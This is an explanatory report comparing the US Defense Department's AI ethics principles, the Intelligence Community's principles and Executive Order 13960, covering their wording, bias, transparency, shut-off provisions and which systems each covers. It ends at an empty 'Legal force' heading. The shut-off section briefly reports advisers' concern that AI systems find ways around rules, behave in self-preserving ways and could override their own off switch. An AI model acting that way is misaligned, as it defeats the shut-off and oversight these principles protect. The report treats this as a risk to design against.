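# The US Intelligence Community's AI ethics principles compared with the Defense Department's principles and Executive Order 13960

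## What are the three documents, and where did each come from?

In 2020 the United States government issued three sets of ethical principles for its own use of artificial intelligence. The Defense Department adopted five principles in February, and the Intelligence Community released six in July. In December, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 13960 set nine for most of the remaining federal agencies. All three sets make general commitments on matters such as lawfulness, human responsibility, bias and reliability. They do not regulate what private companies sell to the public.

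The Defense Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, runs the US military. It took its principles from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee of outside technologists and business leaders created in 2016. The department merged the Board with an older science board in early 2026, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The Intelligence Community (IC) is the group of US intelligence agencies. There were 17 in 2020, and several are part of the Defense Department. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the agencies and issued the IC's principles. EO 13960 came from the president, who directs federal agencies through executive orders. He left the detailed guidance to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White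 House office.

### The Defense principles, February 2020

Breaking Defense's *Intelligence Agencies Release AI Ethics Principles* (2020) traced the Defense Department's principles to a protest by Google workers, who urged the company to leave Project Maven, a military project that used AI to identify objects in video. In July 2018, ExecutiveGov reported that the department would ask the Defense Innovation Board to help it develop AI principles for military use.

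The Board then spent 15 months on the question. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, issued in October 2019, describes two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables with experts, including Turing Award winners, retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. The Board also ran a tabletop exercise and a classified "red team" session to test the draft principles against realistic scenarios and current intelligence on AI in warfare. More than 100 experts contributed, and the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. An informal working group of officials, some from partner countries, met 13 times, according to the report's longer supporting document. The Board heard conflicting views, and Board member Michael McQuade recalled in CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* that some people believed "there is no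 ethical use of AI".

The Board's 16 members voted for the principles at a public meeting in October 2019, as reported in GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. They also made twelve recommendations that they wanted the department to follow whatever wording it chose for the principles, including making the principles official through formal policy and sorting the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk. Because the Board could only advise, the department was free to accept, modify or reject the principles' wording, and it chose to modify it.

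On 24 February 2020 Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, announced that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed him to adopt five principles, for combat and non-combat uses alike. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the department's central AI office, was to coordinate the work of applying them. The adopted text, in JAIC's *A Closer Look*, has five headings:

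- Responsible: staff exercise judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias.
- Traceable: the people concerned understand the technology, and others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each AI capability has defined uses, and the department tests it within them for as long as it is in service.
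- Governable: a capability does what its designers intended, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and has a means of shut-off if it misbehaves.

GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called this list "just about identical" to the Board's. The five headings are nearly identical, but the sentences under them differ more.

| Principle | The Board's wording, October 2019 | The adopted wording, February 2020 |
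|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "technical experts" have an appropriate understanding | "relevant personnel" have an appropriate understanding |
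| Reliable | "domain of use"; "safety, security, and robustness" | "uses"; "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" on "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" on "unintended behavior" |

Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed the JAIC, said that lawyers had made most of the changes so that the language would suit the department, and that the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's text (Air Force Times, *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*). His explanation is general, and the changes do not all have the same effect.

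The loss of "outcomes" is probably the most important change. If an AI system causes harm although everyone followed the correct procedure, people remain responsible for that result under the Board's wording. Under the adopted wording, they are responsible for having developed, deployed and used the system, and whether this extends to the result is open to argument. The Board's supporting document describes a layer of responsibility that begins after hostilities end, when the department holds individuals to account under military law and the United States answers as a state for wrongful acts. Those legal duties exist regardless of the principles, so the deletion removed a stated commitment but did not change the law. Route Fifty's *Pentagon outlines AI ethics principles* (2020) reports that officials at the February briefing admitted they still had to work out "who is held responsible" between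 software development and fielding. That may have made a promise about outcomes awkward, but this is a guess at the motive. The adopted wording also replaced "human beings" with the department's own personnel, which on its face leaves out the contractors who build many of the systems.

Changing "avoid" to "minimize" lowers the aim on unintended bias, because it accepts that some will remain. "Minimize" may be the more realistic word, since the Board itself conceded in a footnote that every AI system carries bias of some kind. The effect of deleting harm to persons is harder to judge. The Board's duty covered only bias that would inadvertently hurt someone. Without that condition, the duty also covers bias that injures nobody, such as a skewed model that orders the wrong spare parts. But the deletion also removes the reason for the principle and any mention of the people it protects.

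Shanahan specifically defended one change, from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel". He argued that it went further than the Board's wording because more people now have to understand the technology. He has a good case, since a commander or an operator may well be relevant personnel but is seldom a technical expert. The weakness is that the department decides who is relevant.

The adopted shut-off principle omits two terms that the Board had included for particular reasons. "Escalatory" referred to the risk that AI systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than commanders can find a way to step back. The Board compared the remedy to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices pass a set threshold. The adopted clause still covers escalation as a kind of "unintended behavior", but it no longer reminds engineers to design for it. The phrase "human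 or automated" was a compromise, Air Force Times reported, in an argument over whether to require that a human be able to turn a system off. Because of the "or", even the Board's version would have allowed a purely automatic shut-off. The adopted version doesn't specify who or what disengages the system.

The changes to the reliability principle drew less notice. Robustness, in engineering, is how well a system keeps working when conditions change or an opponent interferes, while effectiveness is whether it does its job. A system can be effective on the test range and fail outside it, and the Board had warned that AI applications are "often brittle".

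The department strengthened the whole text by changing "should", which the Board had used as an adviser, to "will". It kept the Board's word "appropriate", as in appropriate levels of judgment. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, objected in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that the word is open to many interpretations. Shanahan answered that the principles were deliberately broad because specific restrictions could go out of date and constrain soldiers.

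### The IC principles, July 2020

ODNI was already working on its own list, and its civil liberties chief, Ben Huebner, previewed it at an industry conference. C4ISRNET's *The intelligence community is developing its own AI ethics* dates his appearance to 4 March 2020, nine days after the Defense announcement. "None of them will be surprises," he said of the principles, as Federal News Network reported. ODNI had been "very integrated" with the JAIC's work, and he saw "a lot of consensus". But he said the IC could not copy another organization's list because it had found none, public or private, with the same concerns. One of his concerns was that someone would be tempted to take an analytic tool that works well for one task and use it for another without asking what data its builders tested it on.

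John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, approved the principles in June, and ODNI released them on 23 July 2020. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* has six headings, each with a sentence or two in the first person plural:

- "Respect the Law and Act with Integrity": the IC respects human dignity, rights and freedoms, and complies with the law and with its policies on privacy and civil liberties.
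- "Transparent and Accountable": it gives the public and its customers appropriate information within the limits of security, and provides accountability for AI's use and "its outcomes", the word that the Defense Department had dropped.
- "Objective and Equitable": it takes active steps to find and reduce bias.
- "Human-Centered Development and Use": human judgment tempers what the technology suggests, above all where constitutional rights or civil liberties are at stake.
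- "Secure and Resilient": it follows best practice on reliability, accuracy and security, and guards against adversaries' influence.
- "Informed by Science and Technology": it keeps in touch with researchers inside and outside government.

According to a closing note, the IC's principles supplement an existing code of professional ethics and do not change any law, executive order or policy. They are "general norms" for how agencies use the powers they already have.

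In ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), Ratcliffe said the practical purpose was to guide mission leads and data scientists as they apply technology to intelligence problems. Huebner emphasized intelligence that is objective and that protects privacy and civil liberties. He denied that these aims compete with the mission, telling Breaking Defense that policymakers need unbiased and usable intelligence and that the principles help provide it.

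ODNI's release does not mention the Defense principles, and the IC principles and accompanying guide mention neither those principles nor the Defense Department's process. On a call with reporters on launch day, Huebner said the IC had to write a text that applied equally to 17 agencies with different missions and authorities, while the Defense Department was "doing one document for one department", according to Federal News Network. The IC would therefore begin with principles, add a practical guide, and later publish examples of use from different agencies. Reporters linked the two efforts more firmly. Federal News Network wrote that the IC documents "draw inspiration" from the Defense principles, and Breaking Defense called them an explicit complement. Given what Huebner had said in March about working with the JAIC, some influence is very likely, but the IC did not present its text as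 an adaptation of the department's.

The guide is the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), or IC framework. Data scientists, privacy and civil liberties officers and others in the IC drafted it. It is six pages long, while the document supporting the Defense principles was about 80. It consists mostly of questions under ten headings: purpose and risk, legal obligations, human judgment, undesired bias, testing, versions of a model, documentation, transparency, periodic review, and stewardship. Staff are to ask, for instance, whether a method without AI would reach the same goal at lower risk, whether the person accountable for a system knows they are accountable, and who would have the authority to limit or stop a system that no longer meets the framework. Bias gets the most space, as AFCEA's *Intelligence Applies Ethics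 to Artificial Intelligence* noted.

The framework is labelled "Version 1.0, June 2020" and presented as a "living document" that is "not a checklist". C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Huebner repeated the last point at the launch and told reporters to expect further versions. Dean Souleles, who ran ODNI's AI hub, thought it "too early to define a long list of dos and don'ts". Two agencies can work through the framework's questions, reach opposite answers and both have used it properly. Only a few sentences set firm requirements, such as testing every system for accuracy before deployment.

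### Executive Order 13960, December 2020

Trump signed EO 13960, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government", on 3 December 2020. Its first section, as printed in the Federal Register (2020), cites the Defense principles, the IC principles and the IC framework by title and date. It says such guidelines "ensure" that AI in defense and intelligence will benefit Americans and deserve their trust, which is a strong claim for lists then nine and four months old. The section then introduces the order's own principles as "additional" ones, for purposes "other than national security and defense", so the order adds a third list and leaves the first two in place. *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2020), a White House summary from the same month, says the order's nine principles "build upon" the earlier ones.

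The nine require that agencies' use of AI be:

1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values, including the law on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
2. Purposeful and performance-driven, with benefits that significantly outweigh risks the agency can assess and manage.
3. Accurate, reliable and effective, and in line with the uses for which developers trained the system.
4. Safe, secure and resilient, also under deliberate attack.
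5. Understandable to experts, users and others, as appropriate.
6. Responsible and traceable, with clear human roles and good records.
7. Regularly monitored, with a way to replace or deactivate systems that stray from their intended use.
8. Transparent to Congress and the public, within the limits of privacy and secrecy.
9. Accountable, through safeguards, audits and staff training.

Unlike the other two texts, the order contains a timetable. Trump gave each agency 30 days to name an official responsible for the principles, and gave OMB 180 days to post a plan for its guidance. Agencies also had to prepare a yearly inventory of their non-classified and non-sensitive AI use cases, and to change or retire any use that conflicted with the order. The Defense Department and agencies wholly within the IC are exempt from all these requirements.

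## Where do the principles agree, and where do they differ?

The table gives the wording of the three texts by theme. The quotations come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's published list and the Federal Register. "Nothing" means that the principles omit the theme, even if a related document covers it.

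| Theme | Defense principles | IC principles | EO 13960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and rights | Nothing | "fully comply with applicable legal authorities"; respect "human dignity, rights, and freedoms" | "consistent with the Constitution and all other applicable laws" |
| Human judgment | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment" | Nothing on judgment; human roles "clearly defined, understood, and appropriately assigned" |
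| Bias | "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | "affirmative steps to identify and mitigate bias" | Nothing |
| Transparency | "relevant personnel" understand the technology; "auditable" methods | "appropriate transparency to the public and our customers" | Disclosure to "appropriate stakeholders, including the Congress and the public" |
| Reliability and security | "safety, security, and effectiveness", with testing within "explicit, well-defined uses" | "maximizing reliability, security, and accuracy"; resilience against adversaries | "accurate, reliable, and effective"; resilience against "adversarial manipulation" |
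| Shutting a system off | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | Nothing; a question in the IC framework | Mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" |
| Weighing benefit against risk | Nothing | Nothing; questions in the IC framework | Benefits that "significantly outweigh the risks" |
| Outside science | Nothing | "actively engaging" with "the broader scientific and technology communities" | Nothing |

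The three sets of principles agree most on reliability and responsibility. All call for AI that works and is secure, and all make people answerable for it. The Defense principles and EO 13960 also tie reliability to particular uses, so staff cannot assume a tool that works for one job will work for another. The IC principles have no such limit, which is odd because careless reuse was one of the main worries of Ben Huebner, ODNI's civil liberties chief. The IC framework partly fills the gap by calling for staff to document which uses they did and did not design a system for.

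The sets may differ elsewhere because the organizations have different missions. The Defense Department fights wars, the IC produces analysis, and most other agencies serve the public. The sets may also differ because different offices wrote them in different formats. If mission is the reason, the organizations most exposed to a danger should be the ones that name it in their principles. This is true for only some themes.

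In 2020, officials and reporters briefly compared the sets of principles and mostly stressed their similarities. FedScoop reported that ODNI developed its six principles to be consistent with the Defense Department's and with private-sector principles.

The five Defense principles do not restate existing law. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced them, it explained that they build on an existing framework that includes the Constitution, the federal statutes on the armed forces, treaties and the law of war. The department regarded that framework as "technology-neutral" and meant the principles to address only what AI adds. The IC also had plenty of existing law, but chose to restate it. As a result, an engineer who reads only the Defense principles will find no mention of privacy or civil liberties.

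### Human judgment

The Defense Department's phrase comes from its weapons policy. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses force. The Defense Innovation Board called this "a standard to continue using" and extended it to all kinds of AI, from logistics to health care.

The Board did explain what judgment involves. A commander needs training, knowledge of how the system behaves and an understanding of the situation. The Board compared this to consent, which is valid only if it is voluntary, intentional and informed. Commanders also need real options, including using less force or backing down. Responsibility starts well before any battle, with the people who set a system's requirements, build it and test it. The adopted principle makes personnel responsible from development through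 use, but it describes the level of judgment they should exercise only as "appropriate".

Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who objected to the word "appropriate" in 2020, told PBS that she feared the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". The dispute over the word dated back at least to April 2016, when governments met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. One proposed standard was "meaningful human control". In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), the U.S. delegation doubted that this phrase was helpful. It preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because people shape a weapon's behavior throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack.

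The delegation then answered the charge of vagueness in a statement that the Defense Innovation Board quoted at length. It said it had chosen "appropriate" because there is no "one-size-fits-all" standard. The right level of judgment depends on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it, how close civilians are, how quickly conditions may change, and what the mission and its risks are. New technology may also change the answer. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society bulletin on the talks, objected that the United States had left unclear how much judgment an individual attack would need to be permissible.

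The American reply is partly right, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles has to act faster than one that watches a road for a week. But a standard can vary with circumstances and still list those circumstances and set a minimum. The 2016 statement lists them but sets no minimum, and the 2020 principle does neither. The 2020 principle's wider scope makes the problem worse, because the distance to the nearest civilians doesn't help decide how closely an officer should check promotion software.

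A later American paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), suggests a rather undemanding reading of the standard. In that paper, the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On that view, a weapon could choose its own targets after launch and still satisfy the standard, provided it did what the commander intended.

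The IC principles do specify that human judgment matters "especially" when an action could deprive individuals of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties. For such cases, the U.S. Intelligence Community's framework asks how staff will ensure "individual human involvement and accountability". In other cases, staff are to use the assessed risk to determine at what points, "if any", the process requires a human. This emphasis on rights suits agencies whose most serious power over Americans is surveillance. It offers less to foreigners abroad, the usual subjects of intelligence work, because they generally have no constitutional rights under US case law. The IC principles' promise to respect "human dignity, rights, and freedoms" has no such limit, but it is much less specific.

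The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the five Defense principles, so Federal News Network was mistaken to report it as Defense terminology that the IC avoids. The Board wrote that humans cannot be in the loop all the time. Huebner took much the same position for the IC, where he wanted to work out "where's the human best positioned" for each risk.

Dean Souleles, who ran ODNI's AI hub, illustrated the role of judgment in analysis with an example in 2020. He said software can count the airplanes on a runway every day but can't explain why there are fewer today than yesterday, or what a foreign leader intended by moving them. Today's models can propose explanations, but in the division of labor he described, the analyst has to interpret the count and stand behind the interpretation.

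EO 13960 is the weakest of the three on this theme. An agency could let software decide benefit claims with no human review and still comply with the principle on human roles, as long as it clearly assigned someone responsibility for the software. Other laws, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process, may well require more. A difference in mission cannot explain the omission, because civilian agencies regularly make decisions about individual members of the public. Suchman's problem also applies to the order, whose nine principles use "appropriate" or "appropriately" six times, compared with twice in the Defense principles and once in the IC's.

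### Bias

The Defense Innovation Board chose the word "equitable", which the Defense Department rejected in 2026, over "fairness", the usual term among AI researchers, because the military does not aim to fight fairly. It seeks an unfair advantage, partly in the hope that opponents will decide not to fight.

The Board expected the principle to matter more outside combat, because in combat the department already intends to harm its adversaries, within the limits of law and ethics. For instance, software that selects people for promotion could learn from biased historical records and repeat the bias. The Board also cited a court case in which a judge ruled that Idaho's Medicaid program violated due process. The program had allocated benefits to adults with developmental disabilities using an automated formula that was based on flawed data and that the state had not made public. To guard against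 similar failures, the Board wanted military personnel to have a way to dispute the results such tools produce about them.

In targeting, by contrast, the Board wanted systems to be "appropriately biased" towards enemy combatants and away from civilians. The word "unintended" in the Defense principle matters here because it leaves designers free to favor some outcomes on purpose.

The IC approaches bias as a problem of analysis. Its principle begins with a commitment to "objective intelligence", and its framework cites ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning" and to use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias". (The framework misquotes the first phrase as "assumptions and risks".) The concern is largely with human bias, such as clinging to an earlier judgment or shading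 a conclusion to suit a policy. Souleles saw dealing with biased data as an extension of the same work. He told C4ISRNET that analysts have to understand the biases in their sources, and that this is "not substantially different from core mission of intelligence".

The IC's bias principle is linked to Directive 203, which supports it with some procedures. Agencies must regularly evaluate their analytic products against the directive's standards, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias and politicization. ODNI reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. However, the directive governs only analytic products. It would not cover a biased hiring tool, and it might not cover a tool that helps decide whose messages to collect, unless the tool's errors reached a finished report.

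The U.S. Intelligence Community's framework also accounts for intelligence agencies' deliberate selection of data. They screen out irrelevant material, concentrate on foreign targets and limit their use of information about Americans. The framework calls these intentional "biases" and asks staff to reduce only "undesired bias", which it defines as bias that could "undermine analytic validity and reliability, harm individuals, or impact civil liberties". Even when reducing undesired bias, staff are to consider how much accuracy they would lose and how much bias they are willing to accept.

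The IC's term, "undesired" bias, can cover deliberate choices that the Defense Department's term, "unintended" bias, does not clearly cover. Suppose a team trains a model mainly on messages from one religious community because some of the team's targets belong to that community. The IC definition depends on effects, so it would cover this deliberate selection if the model then cast suspicion on innocent people for their worship. The IC's term is better in this respect. However, the IC framework also lists focusing on targets as an example of acceptable bias, and it has no rule for a choice that is both useful and harmful.

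*ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, ODNI's later directive on the IC's use of AI, separates some of these concerns. It prohibits "unlawful discriminatory bias" and leaves analytic bias to Directive 203. It also adopts the Defense Department's word, "unintended", for bias in general.

None of the nine principles in EO 13960 names bias. The order cites both earlier sets by title, so its drafters knew that each had a principle on the subject. Two of the order's principles partly address bias by requiring agencies to respect civil rights law, which forbids much discrimination, and to use accurate AI. But a model could comply with civil rights law and perform well on average while making far more errors about rural applicants than urban ones. Differences in mission do not explain the omission, because the Board's warning about bias came from a public benefits program, which is much closer to the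 work of the agencies under the order than to anything the military does.

### Transparency

Each set has a different audience. The Defense Department's "traceable" principle is for the "relevant personnel" who build, use or check a system. The Defense Innovation Board took the word from the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had approved in May 2019. The board's suggestions for practice were also internal. Developers would write datasheets recording where data came from and what it was suitable for, systems would keep logs of who used them and why, and testers would probe deployed systems with hypothetical cases to look for bias or brittleness. These measures would help an investigator after an accident, but they would not tell the public which systems the department has.

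The IC promises transparency to "the public and our customers", as far as security, technology, law and policy allow. The promise to customers, who are mainly policymakers, is the more substantial one. Huebner told Federal News Network that if a cabinet member asks how the IC knows something, the briefer can never answer "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us". The framework therefore includes questions about how staff will label AI outputs and how they verified them. For a voice-to-text tool, Huebner wanted the user to know which dialects the test data included, since a tool trained on one region's speech may do badly on another's.

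The public can expect much less. Breaking Defense predicted that internal legal reviews and classified inspector general assessments would be the main ways of holding the IC to account, while public discussion would rely on examples from private business. Huebner accepted that some uses would remain classified and offered to talk about others "in general terms".

Of the three sets of principles, only EO 13960's name Congress. The order makes exceptions for privacy, law enforcement and national security, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" weakens it further. Still, its yearly inventory of AI uses is a specific record that the public can ask for.

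The order emphasizes the public because civilian agencies serve the public directly. Mission does not explain why the IC, the most secretive of the three, promised the public transparency when the Defense Department did not. A more likely reason is that the IC already had a transparency policy to build on. Its AI transparency principle refers to the older Principles of Intelligence Transparency, and the ODNI office that presented the AI principles was responsible for both transparency and civil liberties.

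### Shutting a system off

The Defense Innovation Board argued for a shut-off largely because opposing AI systems could quickly escalate a crisis into what it called a "flash war". Political or diplomatic solutions, the usual ways out of a crisis, take time to devise and communicate. AI may also make signals harder to read. A state can show resolve with a military exercise, but its opponent may struggle to tell what an AI system is for or who is behind a digital attack. Besides circuit breakers, the Board suggested limits on the force a system may use, separation between AI systems in cyber operations, and several layers of authorization.

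The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'" before the members approved the principles. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports that Danny Hillis, a computer designer on the Board, had found that AI systems evolve "very tricky ways around the rules" and that some of this behavior is "kind of self-preserving". Milo Medin of Google suggested using separate hardware to supervise the software, so that the system could not override its own off switch.

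Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that a system slow enough for human intervention would often be too slow to be useful, which is a problem for any rule that a human must always be able to switch it off. According to Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, the Board's draft required only an ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system. Some members thought this left too much to chance, so the Board added the words "human or automated". The Defense Department later removed those words, returning to something close to the draft.

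Even the Defense Innovation Board did not require that people be able to disable every system completely. It pointed out in a footnote that the military may use non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the Defense Department. In the same footnote, the Board called concern about systems that learn to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

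EO 13960 gives broader grounds for shutting off an AI system than the Defense principle, which covers "unintended behavior". Under the order, agencies should be able to replace or deactivate AI whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use "or this order". That includes a system that does exactly what its designers wanted but violates civil liberties. However, the order uses "should" for this provision, which is weaker than the "shall" it uses in the preceding sentence to require regular testing.

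The IC principles do not require AI systems to be built with a way to shut them off. The U.S. Intelligence Community's framework requires staff to settle, before deployment, who will be responsible for "decommissioning" a system, and to consider whether the person who handles ethical concerns has authority to "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". These provisions about authority are useful, but an official with full authority to stop a model may still have no quick way to do so once other tools depend on its output.

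The omission looks like a poor drafting choice rather than a result of the agencies' different missions. Bad intelligence reports can be discarded and missiles can't be recalled, but the order also covers civilian work such as weather forecasting and benefits administration, which doesn't involve weapons either. The Board's fears about escalation also extended to decision aids and cyber operations, and intelligence agencies work on both.

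### Risk and outside science

The remaining gaps in the table are due more to where the drafters put each topic. Only the IC made engagement with outside scientists a principle. The Defense Innovation Board put research and an annual conference on AI safety among its separate recommendations. EO 13960 covers outside expertise in a later section, which directs an existing fellowship program to recruit specialists from industry and academia.

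Only EO 13960 has a principle on risk. It directs agencies to seek uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". Read literally, this requires agencies to look for good uses but does not expressly forbid others. The IC framework sets a lower standard by calling for an assessment of whether the likely negative impacts outweigh the positive ones. But it also calls for considering who will benefit and who will be at risk, which matters when an agency gains from a tool and other people bear the consequences of its errors. The Defense Innovation Board again addressed the issue in a separate recommendation, which called for quick adoption of mature, low-risk applications and closer scrutiny of the rest.

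## Which principles apply to a given AI system, and how binding are they?

Which principles cover an AI system depends on who runs it and, under EO 13960, also on what it is for. The Defense principles have the simplest scope. In a memorandum to senior Defense Department leaders, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks wrote that the principles apply to "all DoD AI capabilities, of any scale", in both warfighting and business (Department of Defense, 2021).

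The scope of the IC principles is less definite. The U.S. Intelligence Community as a whole committed to them, but it meant them to guide staff who develop and use AI "in furtherance of the IC's mission". An analyst's translation tool plainly furthers that mission, though it is unclear whether a tool that sorts the CIA's travel claims does.

### The two exclusions in EO 13960

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) has one exclusion for organizations and another for systems, and it covers an AI system only if neither applies. Section 8(b) excludes the whole Defense Department, along with agencies and parts of agencies whose functions lie "wholly within the Intelligence Community". The order therefore excludes the CIA and the Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, but covers the rest of the Treasury. Section 8(a) also excludes independent regulators, such as the Securities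 and Exchange Commission, through a cross-reference.

Section 9(d) of the order excludes AI in defense or national security systems, AI embedded in common commercial products, and AI research and development, no matter who runs the system. The order uses the definition of a national security system in Title 44 of the U.S. Code. A system qualifies if it involves intelligence activities, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions", or if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Congress exempted routine business systems, such as payroll and personnel management, only from the mission-critical category, so a personnel database that is always classified would still qualify.

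The order then goes further than the statute, exempting systems that meet the statutory definition "or as determined by the agency". This could simply mean that each agency applies the definition to its own systems, but "or" suggests that an agency may also exempt a system that does not meet it. The order sets no criteria for that decision and does not require anyone outside the agency to review it.

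### Five cases

The table shows which sets apply to five systems, taking the principles as issued in 2020.

| System | Defense principles | IC principles | EO 13960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-image classifier, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promotion-screening tool, Army | Yes | No | No |
| Claims tool, Department of Veterans Affairs | No | No | Yes |
| Search tool for crime and intelligence, FBI | No | Yes, at least for intelligence | Doubtful |
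| Word processor with AI features, civilian agency | No | No | No |

The Defense Department's and the Intelligence Community's principles both apply to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's satellite-image classifier, because the agency is part of the Defense Department and the U.S. Code's *Sec. 3003* (2023) lists it as a member of the IC. For the same reason, both sets apply to AI systems at the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the intelligence branches of the armed services.

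Neither set has a rule for conflicts with the other, but both leave existing policy in place, which suggests that staff must satisfy both. The classifier would therefore need a way to be shut off, which the Defense principles require and the IC principles omit. It is less clear who would settle a disagreement between the department and ODNI over, for example, how much bias in the classifier is acceptable.

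The IC principles do not cover a promotion tool for the Army in general, because only the Army's "intelligence elements" belong to the IC. They might cover one that screened only intelligence officers. The Army-wide tool is probably not a national security system either, because personnel management is one of the routine uses that Congress excepted. Executive Order 13960 would therefore probably cover the tool if the order excluded only national security systems, but it also excludes the entire Defense Department.

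As a result, similar software would come under the order at the Department of Agriculture but not at the Army. A soldier affected by the Army's software isn't worse off in every respect, because the Defense principles, unlike the order's, explicitly address bias. But the order doesn't entitle the public to expect the Army's software in an inventory.

The Department of Veterans Affairs is outside both the Defense Department and the IC, so of the three sets of principles, only those in Executive Order 13960 can apply to its claims tool. The order covers AI that agencies use to carry out their missions, improve decisions or give the public a particular benefit, and a claims tool does all of these. The tool is covered even if a contractor built it. It is less clear when coverage begins. Research is exempt, although the principles "should inform" research aimed at future government use, and the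 order does not define where research ends. Officials could therefore describe a trial on real veterans' claims as either research or use.

Suppose FBI agents use one tool to search seized messages in both fraud and espionage cases. The statutory list of IC members includes only the FBI's "intelligence elements", the same phrase it uses for the Army. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that FBI officials maintained that the entire FBI is a member. The Office of the Inspector General (2024) itself referred to "the FBI in its entirety" in a summary of its findings. The Drug Enforcement Administration appears in the same line of the statute, yet only its small intelligence office counts as a member.

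EO 13960 probably applies to the FBI even though the bureau belongs to the Intelligence Community, because section 8(b) depends on an agency's functions, and investigating bank fraud is not an intelligence function. The FBI also treats the order as applying to it. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI's AI Ethics Council is responsible for compliance with both EO 13960 and the IC principles, and that it treats Defense Department guidance as "non-authoritative". The council votes on proposed uses of AI once they move beyond research, and a team that cannot show compliance must revise its plan or retire the tool. The Justice Department's public inventory for 2025 lists 50 FBI uses of AI, according to Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*.

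The exclusion for national security systems is more of a problem because it covers AI used in such systems "in whole or in part". A tool that agents use in espionage cases involves intelligence activities, so Executive Order 13960 seems not to apply to it even when an agent uses it in a fraud case.

The phrase "in part" is also ambiguous. Suppose the FBI ran one copy of the tool on a classified network and another on an ordinary one. If the phrase describes the use of the AI, both copies are exempt, because some of that use takes place in a national security system. If it describes the system, the ordinary copy stays under the order. The second reading makes more sense, because otherwise an agency could exempt any civilian tool by installing one copy on a classified network.

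The IC principles clearly cover the tool's intelligence work. Whether they cover the fraud cases depends on the FBI's own policy. FBI officials told the auditors that Congress's AI requirements for the IC apply only to the bureau's national security systems, but that FBI policies meet the highest standard and apply to every use. A fraud suspect may benefit from both sets of principles, but only while the FBI keeps that policy.

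Executive Order 13960 exempts AI "embedded within common commercial products" and gives word processors as an example. Agencies must still obey privacy, civil rights and security laws when they use such products. In 2020 the exemption mostly concerned features like spelling correction. A word processor can now summarize a case file and draft a letter denying a benefit, and the wording of the exemption still covers it. The order applies to AI that helps with decisions, but this is subject to the exclusions, so the exemption prevails. The exemption doesn't cover a chatbot that an agency buys as a separate product, because the chatbot isn't embedded in another product.

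The Defense and IC principles have no such exemption. Read literally, the phrase "of any scale" brings the Army's word processors under the Defense principles. That may be impractical, since buyers often can't tell what AI a product contains. The FBI told the auditors that it cannot verify some vendors' embedded AI without technical details it usually does not get.

### Legal force

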